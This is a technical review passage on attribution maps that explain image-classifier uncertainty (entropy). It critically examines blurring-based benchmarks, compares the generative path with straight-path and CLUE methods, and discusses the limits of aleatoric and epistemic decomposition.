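Every path from the same reference to the same input gives attributions with the same total, so completeness can't show which path best divides the entropy among the pixels. Nobody knows the correct attribution for each pixel of a real photograph, so Perez and colleagues test a map by blurring the pixels it ranks highest and running the classifier again. They assume that the entropy should fall if those pixels caused the uncertainty.

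Blurring replaces a pixel's brightness with a weighted average of the brightness around it. This removes fine detail without leaving a hard-edged black or white hole, which could itself affect the classifier.

### Two curves from one blurred copy

Perez and colleagues use two tests. Both need a blurred copy $b$ of the input and an order of the pixels taken from the map. Let $S(q)$ be the first fraction $q$ of the image's pixels in this order.

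The entropy information curve starts from the blurred copy and restores the original pixels in order. It follows the entropy

$$E(q) = H\big(r(q)\big), \qquad r_i(q) = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \in S(q) \\ b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The curve starts at $H(b)$ and ends at $H(x)$ for every map, so maps differ only in the curve's shape between these endpoints. A similar test for class scores, the softmax information curve, tracks the predicted class's probability as sharp pixels replace blurred ones. With a good map, a few sharp pixels restore most of that probability.

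Entropy is harder to interpret in this test. A heavily blurred 9 could be almost any digit, so its entropy may be far above the 0.688 nats of the ambiguous original. Restoring the stem would rule out several digits and lower the entropy a lot, although the stem doesn't explain why the classifier's prediction is split between 4 and 9. The curve can therefore fall when a map highlights the pixels that identify the digit, even if it doesn't highlight the ones that make it ambiguous.

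The uncertainty reduction curve is closer to the original question. It starts from the sharp input and blurs the pixels with the largest attributions first:

$$R(q) = \max_{s \le q}\left[\,1 - \frac{H\big(u(s)\big)}{H(x)}\right], \qquad u_i(s) = \begin{cases} b_i & \text{if } i \in S(s) \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fraction compares the entropy after blurring with the entropy before. If blurring the first few pixels lowers the entropy for the ambiguous 9 from 0.688 to 0.092 nats, the score is 0.866, an 86.6% reduction. Because of the maximum, the curve shows the largest reduction so far.

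Only the order of the attributions affects either curve, so the test doesn't measure their sizes. The original two-pixel classifier illustrates this, with resetting a pixel to 0 standing in for blurring it. At the input (1, 1), the entropy is 0.693 nats. Three of the four paths give $x_1$ the larger attribution, so the test resets $x_1$ first, and the entropy falls to 0.017 nats, for a score of 0.975. All three maps get this score, even though the share of $x_2$ is −0.302 nats in one and −0.073 in another. The fourth path ranks $x_2$ first and scores 0.473 after one reset.

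The curves therefore can't be used to check whether an attribution of 0.4 nats has the right size. Squaring every positive attribution would break completeness but leave the uncertainty reduction score unchanged, as long as the test only blurs pixels with positive attributions.

### Keeping the best value

Resetting the second pixel too raises the entropy of the two-pixel image from 0.017 to 0.090 nats. The score remains 0.975 because the curve stays at its earlier maximum. In a real image, the later rise in entropy can be much larger. The invented entropies below are for two maps of the ambiguous 9, which starts at 0.688 nats.

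| Share blurred | Entropy, map A | Score, map A | Entropy, map B | Score, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.273 | 0.50 | 0.273 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.709 | 0.35 | 0.491 |
| 3% | 0.45 | 0.709 | 0.28 | 0.593 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.709 | 0.23 | 0.666 |
| 5% | 1.10 | 0.709 | 0.20 | 0.709 |

Both maps score 0.709 when 5% of the pixels are blurred. At that point, blurring in map A's order has raised the classifier's predictive entropy 60% above its original level, while blurring in map B's order has removed most of the original entropy.

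Keeping the best value is sensible because blurring enough of any digit destroys it, and a rise in uncertainty at that stage reveals little about the pixels at the top of the map. The cause of the uncertainty may have been in the first 2% of pixels ranked by map A, and further blurring may have damaged the rest of the image. But the same rule hides the fault in a map that gives high ranks to many pixels that keep the classifier certain.

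The rule can also make random fluctuations look like success. Suppose a worthless map leaves the entropy either 10% above or 10% below its starting value after each of ten steps, with equal probability and independently at each step. The average change is zero, but in 1,023 of every 1,024 runs the best value is a 10% reduction. Each real step keeps the earlier blurring, so the steps aren't independent and the effect would be smaller. Scoring random pixel orders on the same images would measure this effect.

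The final score also does not reflect how early the reduction came. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adopts the uncertainty reduction curve and reports both its maximum and the area under a normalised, falling version of it, where a smaller area is better. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with up to 5% of the pixels blurred, the blur path had a larger maximum reduction than the straight path (0.896 against 0.773), but the straight path had the smaller area (0.298 against 0.402).

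### Scores on digits, clothes and faces

Perez and colleagues tested five classification tasks on images the models had not seen in training. Two tasks use small greyscale images: MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing items, the latter in ten classes. The other three use celebrity photographs from CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels, with one task each for smiles, eyebrows and bags under the eyes.

The most informative comparison is between the generative path and a straight path from the same kind of reference image. Both methods search for the reference in the same way, so the difference in their scores mainly reflects the path. These are the uncertainty reduction scores, with the amount of blurring given as a share of the image's information:

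| Task | Share blurred | Generative path | Straight path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 0.866 | 0.872 | −0.006 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.386 | 0.431 | −0.045 |
| Smiles | 10% | 0.389 | 0.215 | +0.174 |
| Eyebrows | 10% | 0.278 | 0.244 | +0.034 |
| Eye bags | 10% | 0.233 | 0.179 | +0.054 |

By this measure, the generative path does no better than the straight path on the greyscale images. It performs equally well on MNIST and slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST. Anyone who only needs to rank pixels in such images could integrate along a straight line from the reference, without the second search or the decoder's Jacobian.

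On the face images, the generative path scores higher than the straight path in all three tasks, but the ratio varies from 1.8 for smiles to only 1.14 for eyebrows. A possible explanation is that a smile moves the corners of the mouth and reshapes the cheeks, so a straight line between two photographs passes through faces with two overlapping mouths. Bags under the eyes are mostly shading, which a straight line can darken or lighten without producing a double image. That would fit the smaller gain for eye bags, although three tasks are too few to test the idea.

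The scores for faces are also low in absolute terms. Blurring 10% of the information, in the order given by the generative path, removes only 23% of the entropy for eye bags and 39% for smiles. The map may have missed some of the cause of the uncertainty, the cause may extend over more of the face than the test blurred, or blurring may be a poor way to remove it.

Perez and colleagues' table doesn't include error bars, which matters most for the small differences. If the difference between the two paths' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, its average over 400 images would have a standard error of 0.01. The MNIST difference of −0.006 would then be indistinguishable from zero, while the smile difference of 0.174 would be far too large to be due to chance. With 100 images, the standard error would be 0.02, and the eyebrow difference of 0.034 would be doubtful.

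Even those error bars would reflect only the variation from the choice of test images. Retraining the classifier and the VAE from different initial weights could also change the scores, and we can't tell by how much from a single trained pair.

### The other methods in the comparison

The benchmark also includes CLUE, SHAP, LIME and XRAI. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and XRAI adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image. Perez and colleagues conclude that their framework outperforms the alternatives, and that ordinary forms of SHAP and integrated gradients adapt poorly to explaining uncertainty.

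This conclusion is about the whole framework. The straight path from a searched reference uses half of the framework's method, so it is hardly an independent competitor. On MNIST, replacing the generative path with a straight one does not worsen the results, so if the framework beats older methods there, the improvement comes mostly from the reference image.

The results of Wang and colleagues also support this reading. They compared CLUE with a straight path from a white image, a reference that doesn't guarantee low entropy. The scores below are for blurring up to 5% of the pixels, or about 39 in an MNIST digit. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes.

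| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.874 | 0.628 | 0.148 | 0.352 |
| δ-CLUE | 0.901 | 0.577 | 0.150 | 0.295 |
| Straight path from white | 0.725 | 0.827 | 0.270 | 0.773 |
| Blur path | 0.515 | 0.971 | 0.318 | 0.896 |

On MNIST, CLUE's difference between two images outperforms a path integral from an unsuitable reference. The search for a less uncertain digit evidently finds most of the relevant pixels without gradients along a path. On the colour images, CLUE and δ-CLUE fall well behind. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the generative models, which have difficulty turning complex images into less uncertain ones.

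The generative path needs the same kind of generator, so it could have the same trouble on such images. Its good results on CelebA don't rule this out, because those photographs all show a face, usually in a similar position, whereas CIFAR-10 mixes animals and vehicles in many poses.

The 0.874 that Wang and colleagues reported for CLUE isn't directly comparable with the 0.866 for the generative path in Perez and colleagues' table. Wang and colleagues explained epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble of five networks, used only the 100 most uncertain MNIST images, and reported medians. They also measured blurring by the number of pixels blurred, which need not match a share of the image's information, and chose a separate blur for each image.

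### The generator's size and the width of the blur

In their supplement, Perez and colleagues tested how the length of the VAE's codes affects the uncertainty reduction score on MNIST. With 1% of the information blurred, the score rose from 0.474 with 4-dimensional codes to 0.743 with 32-dimensional ones, and longer codes brought little further gain.

A likely reason is that four numbers can't record the small features that make a digit ambiguous. The search for a reference then replaces the digit with a more generic one, which differs from the original in many ways unrelated to the uncertainty. The test can't separate this effect from changes in the path, because a new VAE changes the reference, the reconstruction and every image in between.

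Because of this levelling-off, users don't need to fine-tune the length of the code once it is long enough. The figure of 32 applies only to MNIST, and more complex images probably need longer codes. Anyone who tries several lengths should choose between them on one set of images and compute the final score on another, because otherwise the best length will look slightly better than it is.

Judging by the 0.743, most of the reduction on MNIST also seems to come very early. If the VAE in the main benchmark behaved similarly, the first 1% of the information accounted for about six-sevenths of the 0.866 reduction at 5%. For these digits, the test mainly checks whether a map ranks a few of the right pixels highest.

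Perez and colleagues also show that the results depend on the width of the blur. For example, suppose a stroke has a one-pixel gap, so that a row of pixels is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. A narrow blur that gives the pixel itself a weight of one half and each neighbour a quarter raises the gap from 0 to 0.5. This half closes the loop, and the classifier might become much surer of a 9. If the gap is three pixels wide, the same blur leaves its middle pixel at 0, because both neighbours are also 0. A wider blur would brighten the middle pixel but also smear any strokes the test selects.

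Two equally accurate maps could get different scores on different digits because the blur closes a gap in one digit but not in the other. The ranking of methods could also change with the width of the blur. A narrow blur mostly affects edges and thin lines, so it favours maps that emphasise them.

Wang and colleagues fit the blur to each image. They try widths from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.2 and keep the one that gives the blurred image the lowest uncertainty. They argue that a fixed width would be unfair, since a narrow blur may do nothing and a wide one may produce an image unlike the training data. Fitting the width makes the blur more likely to repair the image. But because the reported reduction uses the best of 101 widths for each image and the maximum along the curve, it is an optimistic estimate of what blurring the top pixels would achieve in practice. Comparisons between methods are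 more reliable than the absolute figures, as long as every method is tested with the same widths.

### What a fall in entropy can show

The argument for a generative path is that gradients are unreliable at unrealistic images. But the blurring tests also run the classifier on unrealistic images, since they blur scattered patches of digits and faces. Schiller and colleagues point out that replacing pixels can push an image outside the training distribution, which adds new uncertainty while removing the old. A correct map could then get a low score. An incorrect map could also get a high score, because a classifier may become very confident about an image that no longer resembles any digit.

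Blurring also tends to raise aleatoric uncertainty, because losing detail makes an image more ambiguous. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict their test to epistemic uncertainty. The benchmark of Perez and colleagues measures total entropy, so the added ambiguity can offset the drop from removing a genuine cause of uncertainty. Keeping the best value hides part of this effect.

Another problem with the test is that it measures the effect of changing pixels, which their shares of the uncertainty don't predict. For the gap in the ambiguous 9, blurring at least moves the pixels towards the reference, which has ink there. For a bent stem, the reference straightens the bend, but blurring only softens it. If the bend makes the classifier unsure, a map that identifies it perfectly may still score poorly.

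Replacing the top pixels with those of the reference image would match the attributions better. But it would also favour any method that used that reference, because the reference is chosen so that replacing every pixel removes nearly all the entropy.

The most serious objection is that a fall in entropy doesn't show that blurring has removed the cause of the uncertainty. A classifier might be unsure between 4 and 9 because of a gap in the loop, and blurring part of the stem might lower the entropy by making the digit look more like a 4. The score measures only whether changing the selected pixels makes the classifier more certain, and it may become certain of a different class than the one it first predicted. Reporting the predicted class after blurring would at least reveal when this happens.

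Tests in which the cause of the uncertainty is known can check an attribution map directly. Schiller and colleagues describe a test in which Iversen and colleagues add noise of known strength. Wang and colleagues instead replaced a 10-by-10-pixel square in each image with the square in the same position from a randomly chosen training image. They kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose the most. For each map, they then found the 10-by-10 square with the highest average attribution and counted it as correct if the area it shared with the replaced square was more than half the total area the two squares covered.

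The table compares the results with the blurring scores at 5% of the pixels. UA-Backprop is Wang and colleagues' own method, which sends the uncertainty back through the network in a single pass. FullGrad combines gradients from the input and from inside the network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, blurring | CIFAR-10, squares found | SVHN, blurring | SVHN, squares found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.848 | 28.5% | 0.758 | 12.4% |
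| FullGrad | 0.772 | 28.5% | 0.709 | 11.4% |
| Straight path from white | 0.827 | 9.0% | 0.773 | 5.2% |
| Blur path | 0.971 | 12.5% | 0.896 | 7.8% |
| CLUE | 0.628 | 21.0% | 0.352 | 4.2% |

The blur path has the best blurring score on both datasets but finds fewer than half as many squares as FullGrad on CIFAR-10. CLUE has the lowest blurring score in the table and finds more squares there than either path method. On SVHN, the straight path removes 77% of the uncertainty in the blurring test but finds the planted square in only 5.2% of images. In a 32-by-32 image, a randomly placed square would pass about 4% of the time.

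These results show that a high blurring score is weak evidence that a map has located the source of the uncertainty. They don't prove that the blurring scores are wrong, because the two tests use different images and the planted squares suit methods that give broad, smooth maps. A path method could produce a reasonable map that marks only the edges of a planted square, where it clashes with its surroundings, and still fail the overlap criterion. Neither test included the generative path, so how well it would find planted squares is unknown.

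### Whether different measures agree

Schiller and colleagues tested which measures of an uncertainty map can be trusted. They applied eight metrics to MNIST and to Wine Quality, a table of wines with 11 measurements each. Their maps explain the variance of predictions rather than the entropy. They got a set of predictions from one network by randomly switching off units (dropout) or connections (dropconnect), made an ordinary attribution map for each prediction, and used the variance of each pixel's attribution as its uncertainty score.

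One of the eight metrics, feature flipping, closely resembles the uncertainty reduction test. On MNIST, it blurs pixels in order of their scores and measures the area under the curve of uncertainty against pixels blurred, where a lower area is better. The curve plots the uncertainty at each step rather than the lowest value so far, so a later rise worsens the map's score.

The four attribution methods scored almost the same on feature flipping on MNIST. Their areas ranged from 0.745 to 0.749 with dropout and from 0.490 to 0.512 with dropconnect. Switching from dropout to dropconnect lowered the areas by about a third, which is many times larger than any difference between the methods.

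The scores also varied between images, with a standard deviation that was on average 1.2 times their mean. With dropconnect, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, so an average over the 500 test images would have a standard error of about 0.027. This is larger than the range of the four methods' average scores. Comparing methods on the same images could give a more precise answer, but the ranking of the methods also changed from image to image. Agreement between the rankings was 0.261, on a scale where 1 means that every image ranks the methods identically and 0 means no relation.

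Schiller and colleagues also checked whether different methods produced good maps for the same images. For feature flipping on MNIST, the rank correlation between methods was only 0.036, compared with 0.821 on Wine Quality. Most of these correlations across the eight metrics were below 0.5. They caution that a low correlation doesn't necessarily discredit a metric, since different methods may do well on different images. They are more concerned when unstable rankings and large variation occur together, as with feature flipping on MNIST.

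They suggest that the MNIST digits were too easy. When the initial uncertainty is small, a tiny change after blurring can be a large relative change. The uncertainty reduction curve is also relative, because it divides by $H(x)$. If an image has an entropy of 0.02 nats, a fall of 0.01 nats scores 0.5, the same as a fall of 0.344 nats for the ambiguous 9. Testing only images with substantial entropy avoids this problem, as does reporting the reduction in nats.

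Another of the eight metrics needs no blurring. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 patches in each MNIST image, turning black pixels white and white pixels black. If a map explains uncertainty, a disturbed patch should move up in its ranking. They measured the movement as

$$\frac{\text{old rank} - \text{new rank}}{\text{old rank}}$$

where rank 1 is the pixel with the largest attribution. The average was negative for every combination of methods, from −0.144 to −0.440, so the disturbed patches fell in rank by this measure. On Wine Quality, moving a measurement far outside its usual range raised its rank as expected with the three gradient-based and related methods, which averaged about 0.7. It lowered the rank with SHAP and LIME.

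The formula gives falls in rank more weight than rises, so the negative averages on MNIST don't necessarily mean that pixels typically fell in rank. A pixel that drops from rank 100 to rank 200 scores −1, while one that climbs from 200 to 100 scores 0.5. If both happen equally often, the average is −0.25, although the typical rank hasn't changed. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the maps or the metric, and mention the choice of disturbance as a possible cause. Either way, the inverted patches didn't reliably stand out in the maps, even though inversion changes a digit drastically.

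A second measure of the same property compares each map with a mathematical approximation of how dropout or dropconnect should spread uncertainty to the pixels. Its scores barely correlated with the changes in rank. Schiller and colleagues infer that the two measures capture different aspects of quality and conclude that no single metric is enough.

Schiller and colleagues didn't test the generative path. Unlike entropy maps, their maps can't show that a pixel makes the classifier more certain, because a variance can't be negative. Their findings are therefore more informative about the tests than about the method of Perez and colleagues. A benchmark that relies mainly on blurring needs support from other kinds of test, especially on MNIST, where Schiller and colleagues' blurring scores were least stable.

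### The lack of an independent replication

No other group seems to have published a replication of the generative path's scores, the most important result, since the paper appeared in 2022. Wang and colleagues came closest. They used Featurespace's public code for the straight and blur paths, which confirms that other researchers can use the test, but they left out the generative path. They objected that methods of this kind need an optimisation for each image and that generative models are hard to train for complex tasks.

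The closest model for a replication is *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024), which deals with class scores. It rechecked a method that aims to remove noise from integrated gradients and related path methods. Singhi and Kumari tested ten networks on 33,000 to 39,000 photographs each, using information curves of the kind that Perez and colleagues adapted to entropy. The results mostly matched the original claims, but the public code lacked much of what was needed to compute the scores, so Singhi and Kumari wrote it themselves.

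Anyone who repeats the entropy benchmark should account for hardware, because the study found that maps from guided integrated gradients looked strikingly different on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor. A difference between two methods could therefore come partly from the hardware. The number of steps along the path also affected the scores, particularly for the noise-removal method, so a replication should check whether the face scores, which were computed with only 25 steps, change when more steps are used.

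The smile task would be the best place to start because it provides the strongest evidence for the generative path. Training the classifier and VAE several more times would show whether the advantage of 0.174 persists, and scoring random pixel orders would show how much of each score comes from keeping the best value. Adding a known source of uncertainty to the same photographs would test whether the path with the higher score also attributes the uncertainty to the right pixels.

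## Where the map is informative and where it misleads

An entropy map is easiest to trust when the generator reproduces the image well, a close reference removes the classifier's uncertainty, and that uncertainty comes from one small part of the image. Photographs of faces often meet these conditions. Perez and colleagues show a CelebA photograph labelled as smiling, with arched eyebrows and no bags under the eyes, and make a separate map for each of the three classifiers that detect these features. In their face examples, the attributions stay around the mouth, cheeks or eyebrows, depending on the classifier's task.

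All three maps are for the same photograph, so the differences between them must come from the classifiers. A method that only marked the edges of a face would give the same map for each classifier.

In an invented example, a smile classifier has an entropy of 0.65 nats on a photograph and almost none on the reference. The attributions are 0.48 nats for the corners of the mouth, 0.20 for the cheeks, −0.05 for the eyes and 0.02 for everything else. The map shows the mouth as the main difference between this photograph and one the classifier would classify with confidence. The cheeks also add to the uncertainty, and the eyes slightly reduce it.

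For MNIST, Perez and colleagues also print the images along the path in a row, which makes it easy to see how a clear digit becomes an ambiguous one. The attributions then show which of the visible changes raised the entropy.

Highlighting a sensible location is still weak evidence that a map is right. Perez and colleagues judged these examples by eye, and most people expect a smile classifier to be unsure about the mouth. If the classifier had learnt to rely on the lighting instead, a map that highlighted the mouth would be wrong but look more convincing than a correct one.

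### Confident mistakes

When the classifier is confidently wrong, the map has very little uncertainty to attribute to pixels. If the classifier gives a badly written 4 a probability of 0.997 of being a 9, the entropy is about 0.02 nats. Even with a reference entropy as low as 0.01 nats, only about 0.01 nats remain to attribute.

Plotting software often scales the colours to the largest attribution, which makes a map of 0.02 nats look as vivid as one of 0.688 nats. Printing $H(x)$ beside the map and using the same colour scale for every image avoids this.

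Predictive entropy is often so low that a map has almost nothing to explain. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping people from copying a classifier through its outputs, measured the confidence of several well-trained networks on CIFAR-10. For at least half of the images, all the classes other than the top one shared less than a millionth of the probability, which puts the entropy below 0.00002 nats. A map is more useful for the 2.4% to 13.4% of images, depending on the network, whose top two log probabilities differed by less than 1, because their entropy must be at least 0.582 nats.

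Those figures come from an ordinary evaluation set, but classifiers can also be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so as an input moves in any fixed direction, the logits eventually change at constant rates. The gap between the top two logits then usually keeps widening, and the entropy falls. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives an entropy of 0.582 nats, and a gap of 8 gives 0.003. Pixel values are bounded, which limits how far this can go for real images.

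The concern is old, though. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) quotes about ten warnings against treating a classifier's output as a measure of the model's uncertainty. One, from Hein and colleagues in 2019, is that this output cannot be used to identify inputs far from the training data as out-of-distribution.

Overlap in the network's final layer may be a more important cause than growing logits, according to work by Pearce and colleagues that *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarises. An unfamiliar object can produce nearly the same values in that layer as a familiar one. The classifier then gives both nearly the same probabilities, and no calculation based on those probabilities can tell them apart.

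Researchers often respond to overconfidence by training the classifier to be less confident on a sample of unfamiliar images. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) argues that researchers usually choose this sample by rules of thumb, which may miss the regions where overconfidence is most likely. Another option is to estimate errors separately. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes ConfidNet, a small network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class, which is usually low for mistakes even when the top probability is high. If ConfidNet predicts a low value for an image with 0.02 nats of entropy, someone should look at the image, but the entropy map won't help them.

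Calibration also changes the size of the attributions. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by the same number. Dividing by 2 never changes the predicted class, but with two classes whose logits differ by 4, it raises the entropy from 0.090 to 0.365 nats. The map would then distribute about four times as much entropy across the pixels of the same image. Any calibration should therefore be done before computing the map, and maps from differently calibrated classifiers aren't comparable in nats.

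### Causes the generator can't draw

Suppose a smile classifier's prediction has an entropy of 0.66 nats for a photograph of a person holding a hand in front of their mouth. A VAE trained on few images of hands may reconstruct the face with an ordinary mouth, for which the entropy is only 0.12 nats. The residual segment then accounts for most of the entropy. The problem is visible in the entropy budget and in the reconstruction, where the hand is missing.

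The residual map may still mark the hand, along with every other detail the decoder missed. A more direct test is to copy the mouth region from the reconstruction into the photograph and run the classifier again. If the entropy falls from 0.66 to near 0.12 nats, the hand caused the uncertainty.

If the decoder replaces the hand with something it learned in training, such as a wide-open mouth, and the classifier's uncertainty is about the same for both, the budget doesn't reveal the replacement. Only comparing the two images would reveal it.

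The leash and the human hand in Perez and colleagues' dog-versus-cat photograph are objects of this kind, but ordinary integrated gradients produced the map that marked them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a VAE trained on pets would reproduce a leash well enough for the generative-path method to mark it.

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the ordinary explanation, when epistemic uncertainty is high, with a notice that the model lacks training for this kind of input. As an example, they took the MNIST test image with the highest epistemic uncertainty and tried to explain it by comparing it with the nearest training image of a different class. They found that the comparison offered no meaningful insight.

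A generative reference might do somewhat better because it resembles the input more closely, but it can't supply a clear version of something that isn't a digit. Withholding the map makes sense in that case. But withholding it whenever epistemic uncertainty is high would also remove maps for unusual images that the decoder can reproduce, which are among the images people most want explained. It seems better to decide based on whether the reconstruction keeps the unusual feature than on the amount of epistemic uncertainty alone.

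### Doubt without a location

The map can mislead when the cause of the uncertainty affects the whole image. A poor scan might leave every stroke of a well-formed 9 at 40% of its normal brightness and raise the classifier's entropy to 0.60 nats. If the classifier's entropy on the reference image is zero and the attribution is split equally among the digit's 100 stroke pixels, each pixel gets 0.006 nats. The map is then a faint copy of the digit, which could suggest that every stroke is badly drawn.

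The share of the entropy attributed to the top pixels helps to show whether the doubt is concentrated in a few pixels or spread across many. If the doubt came from a gap in the loop, eight pixels, or about 1% of an MNIST image, might account for 0.40 of the 0.60 nats. In the dim digit, the top eight account for 0.048. Scaling the colours to the largest attribution would hide this difference too.

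A VAE trained on MNIST may not be able to produce dim digits, because nearly all the training digits are bright. Its reconstruction of a dim digit would then be bright and clear, and most of the entropy would move to the residual segment. So a large residual doesn't necessarily mean that the decoder has removed an object.

A scattered map can also come from noisy gradients, so its appearance alone doesn't identify the cause. The best check is to correct a suspected flaw across the whole image and run the classifier again. If doubling the brightness of the dim 9 lowers the entropy from 0.60 to 0.05 nats, poor contrast explains nearly all of the uncertainty, and saying so is a better explanation than any map. Sharpening or rotating the image can test for poor focus or an unusual angle in the same way.

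### Ambiguous images and missing knowledge

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give an example of why the type of uncertainty matters. If a classifier is unsure about a clearly visible but unfamiliar object, it makes sense to ask a human. If something hides the object completely, a human can't identify it either, and the solution is to take another picture. The entropy of a single network can be the same in both cases, and so can the total of its map.

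Formulas meant to split the uncertainty of such a network don't solve this. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on three datasets and found little justification for splitting uncertainty in models that have no explicit epistemic part. Ensembles performed best. Perez and colleagues' separate maps also require a set of models, but researchers disagree about how well even an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

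Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods for producing a distribution of predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They split the entropy with the same formula that Perez and colleagues use. Under every method, photographs with a high aleatoric estimate also tended to have a high epistemic one (rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99). They concluded that the two estimates capture nearly the same thing.

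De Jong and colleagues reject this use of correlation. If ambiguous photographs also tend to be rare in the training data, two perfect estimates would still be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues had allowed for this. Using a related formula, they compared disagreement among human labellers with the models' epistemic estimates and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. Errors in either would lower that figure, so the true value could be higher, but the errors would have to be large for it to reach 0.78.

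To avoid relying on correlation, de Jong and colleagues changed one source of uncertainty at a time. They trained on smaller subsets of the data to increase epistemic uncertainty, and shuffled some of the training labels to increase aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate closely followed the loss of accuracy from training on less data and barely changed with wrong labels (correlation 0.015). The aleatoric estimate followed the wrong labels, as it should, but it also changed with the amount of training data (correlation 0.947), even though more training data doesn't make an image more or less ambiguous.

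If this carries over to maps, the epistemic map is more trustworthy than the aleatoric one. It may not carry over, because the experiment measured averages over datasets, while a map splits the uncertainty of each pixel. De Jong and colleagues caution that a good average doesn't guarantee a correct split even for a single image.

The map also depends on how the ensemble was built. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the epistemic estimates were very small and the two kinds of uncertainty were almost fully mixed. The overall error score (lower is better) was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Many practical classifiers start from pretrained weights, so a nearly blank epistemic map may only mean that the models are too similar.

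The formula also limits how large the epistemic part can be. With two classes, the total uncertainty can't exceed 0.693 nats, so if the individual models' entropies average 0.65 nats, the epistemic part is at most 0.043 nats, even if the image is unlike the training data.

A more basic objection is that how much uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on how we use the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) considers two ways of using the same ensemble. If we keep the members separate and are unsure which one to use, their disagreement counts as epistemic. If we treat their average as one model, the total uncertainty is the same, but all of it conventionally counts as aleatoric. An epistemic map therefore needs a label stating which models it compares.

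Ensemble members can also agree and be wrong. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods against known correct values. For squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the plausible true values plus the squared distance between their mean and the model's prediction. If the plausible values have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5, and the model predicts 5, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. A method that measures only the spread would give 0.5 at best. Most of the methods missed the model's bias in this way.

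These tests used tables of numbers and numerical predictions, so they don't show how large the problem is for images. But if every classifier in a set is too simple, they could also share a mistake, and the epistemic map would miss it.

Even a correct amount of epistemic uncertainty can hide which classes are involved. As Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out, 0.3 nats could mean confusion between two harmless conditions or between a harmless and a dangerous one. They note that the epistemic part divides exactly by class, with class $c$ contributing

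$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_c^{(m)} \log\frac{f_c^{(m)}}{\bar f_c}$$

The gradient of this expression is the class-$c$ term in the formula for the epistemic map. If we leave out the sum over classes, we get one epistemic map per class, and the maps add up to the original. This requires a separate gradient calculation for each class.

Toure and Stephens also found that the quality of the ensemble affected the uncertainty estimates at least as much as the choice of formula. Better maps may therefore depend more on training a varied ensemble than on refining how the uncertainty is split. One way to test an ensemble is to retrain it on half of the data. The epistemic attributions should grow for most images, while the aleatoric ones should stay roughly the same.

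### Small changes to the image

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) report that explanations of class scores tend to be less stable where epistemic uncertainty is higher. They sorted test examples from three tables of measurements, for wine, beans and rice, into groups with low, medium and high epistemic uncertainty. For 50 examples from each group, they added slight noise and compared SHAP's ranking of the features before and after. For all three tables and all three noise levels, the rankings were most stable in the low group, somewhat less stable in the medium group and much less stable in the high group.

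Mikriukov and colleagues also tested integrated gradients on 100 photographs of tomato leaves. As they added more noise, the average epistemic uncertainty rose and the maps looked less like the originals. Across the noise levels, uncertainty and similarity to the originals had a rank correlation of −1.0. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any quantity that rises steadily with noise would have the same correlation with any quantity that falls steadily. It doesn't show that the more uncertain photographs had less stable maps at a given noise level, although the few examples they display fit that pattern.

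In another experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues tested whether the explanations pick out features that matter to the model. They replaced SHAP's top-ranked features with typical values, and the log-odds of the prediction changed much less for uncertain examples than for confident ones. They infer that explanations of uncertain predictions often miss the important features. But an uncertain prediction may have less evidence to remove. If the log-odds start at 0.2, removing all the evidence changes them by only 0.2, while for a confident prediction they might change by 5.

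Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern for aleatoric uncertainty. On ten tabular datasets, they measured how much SHAP's attributions could change when the input changed slightly. When they estimated aleatoric uncertainty with the entropy formula, SHAP was less robust for more uncertain examples on every dataset, though the correlations were modest (0.14 to 0.56).

None of these experiments explained entropy or used a generative path, so applying their results to entropy maps is an inference. The inference is plausible because entropy maps use gradients of the same probabilities, and people make them mainly for uncertain images. But a VAE can't reproduce fine noise, so adding such noise might hardly change the two codes. The generative part of the map could then be quite stable, with most of the change appearing in the residual part.

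We can test this for a particular image, much as restarts test the reference search, by adding faint noise to several copies, repeating the whole procedure on each, and comparing the attributions of whole regions. We should leave out any copy on which the entropy changes noticeably, because its map ought to be different.

### Why a high attribution isn't a repair instruction

Fixing a region with a large positive attribution may not reduce the classifier's uncertainty if another region is enough to cause it on its own.

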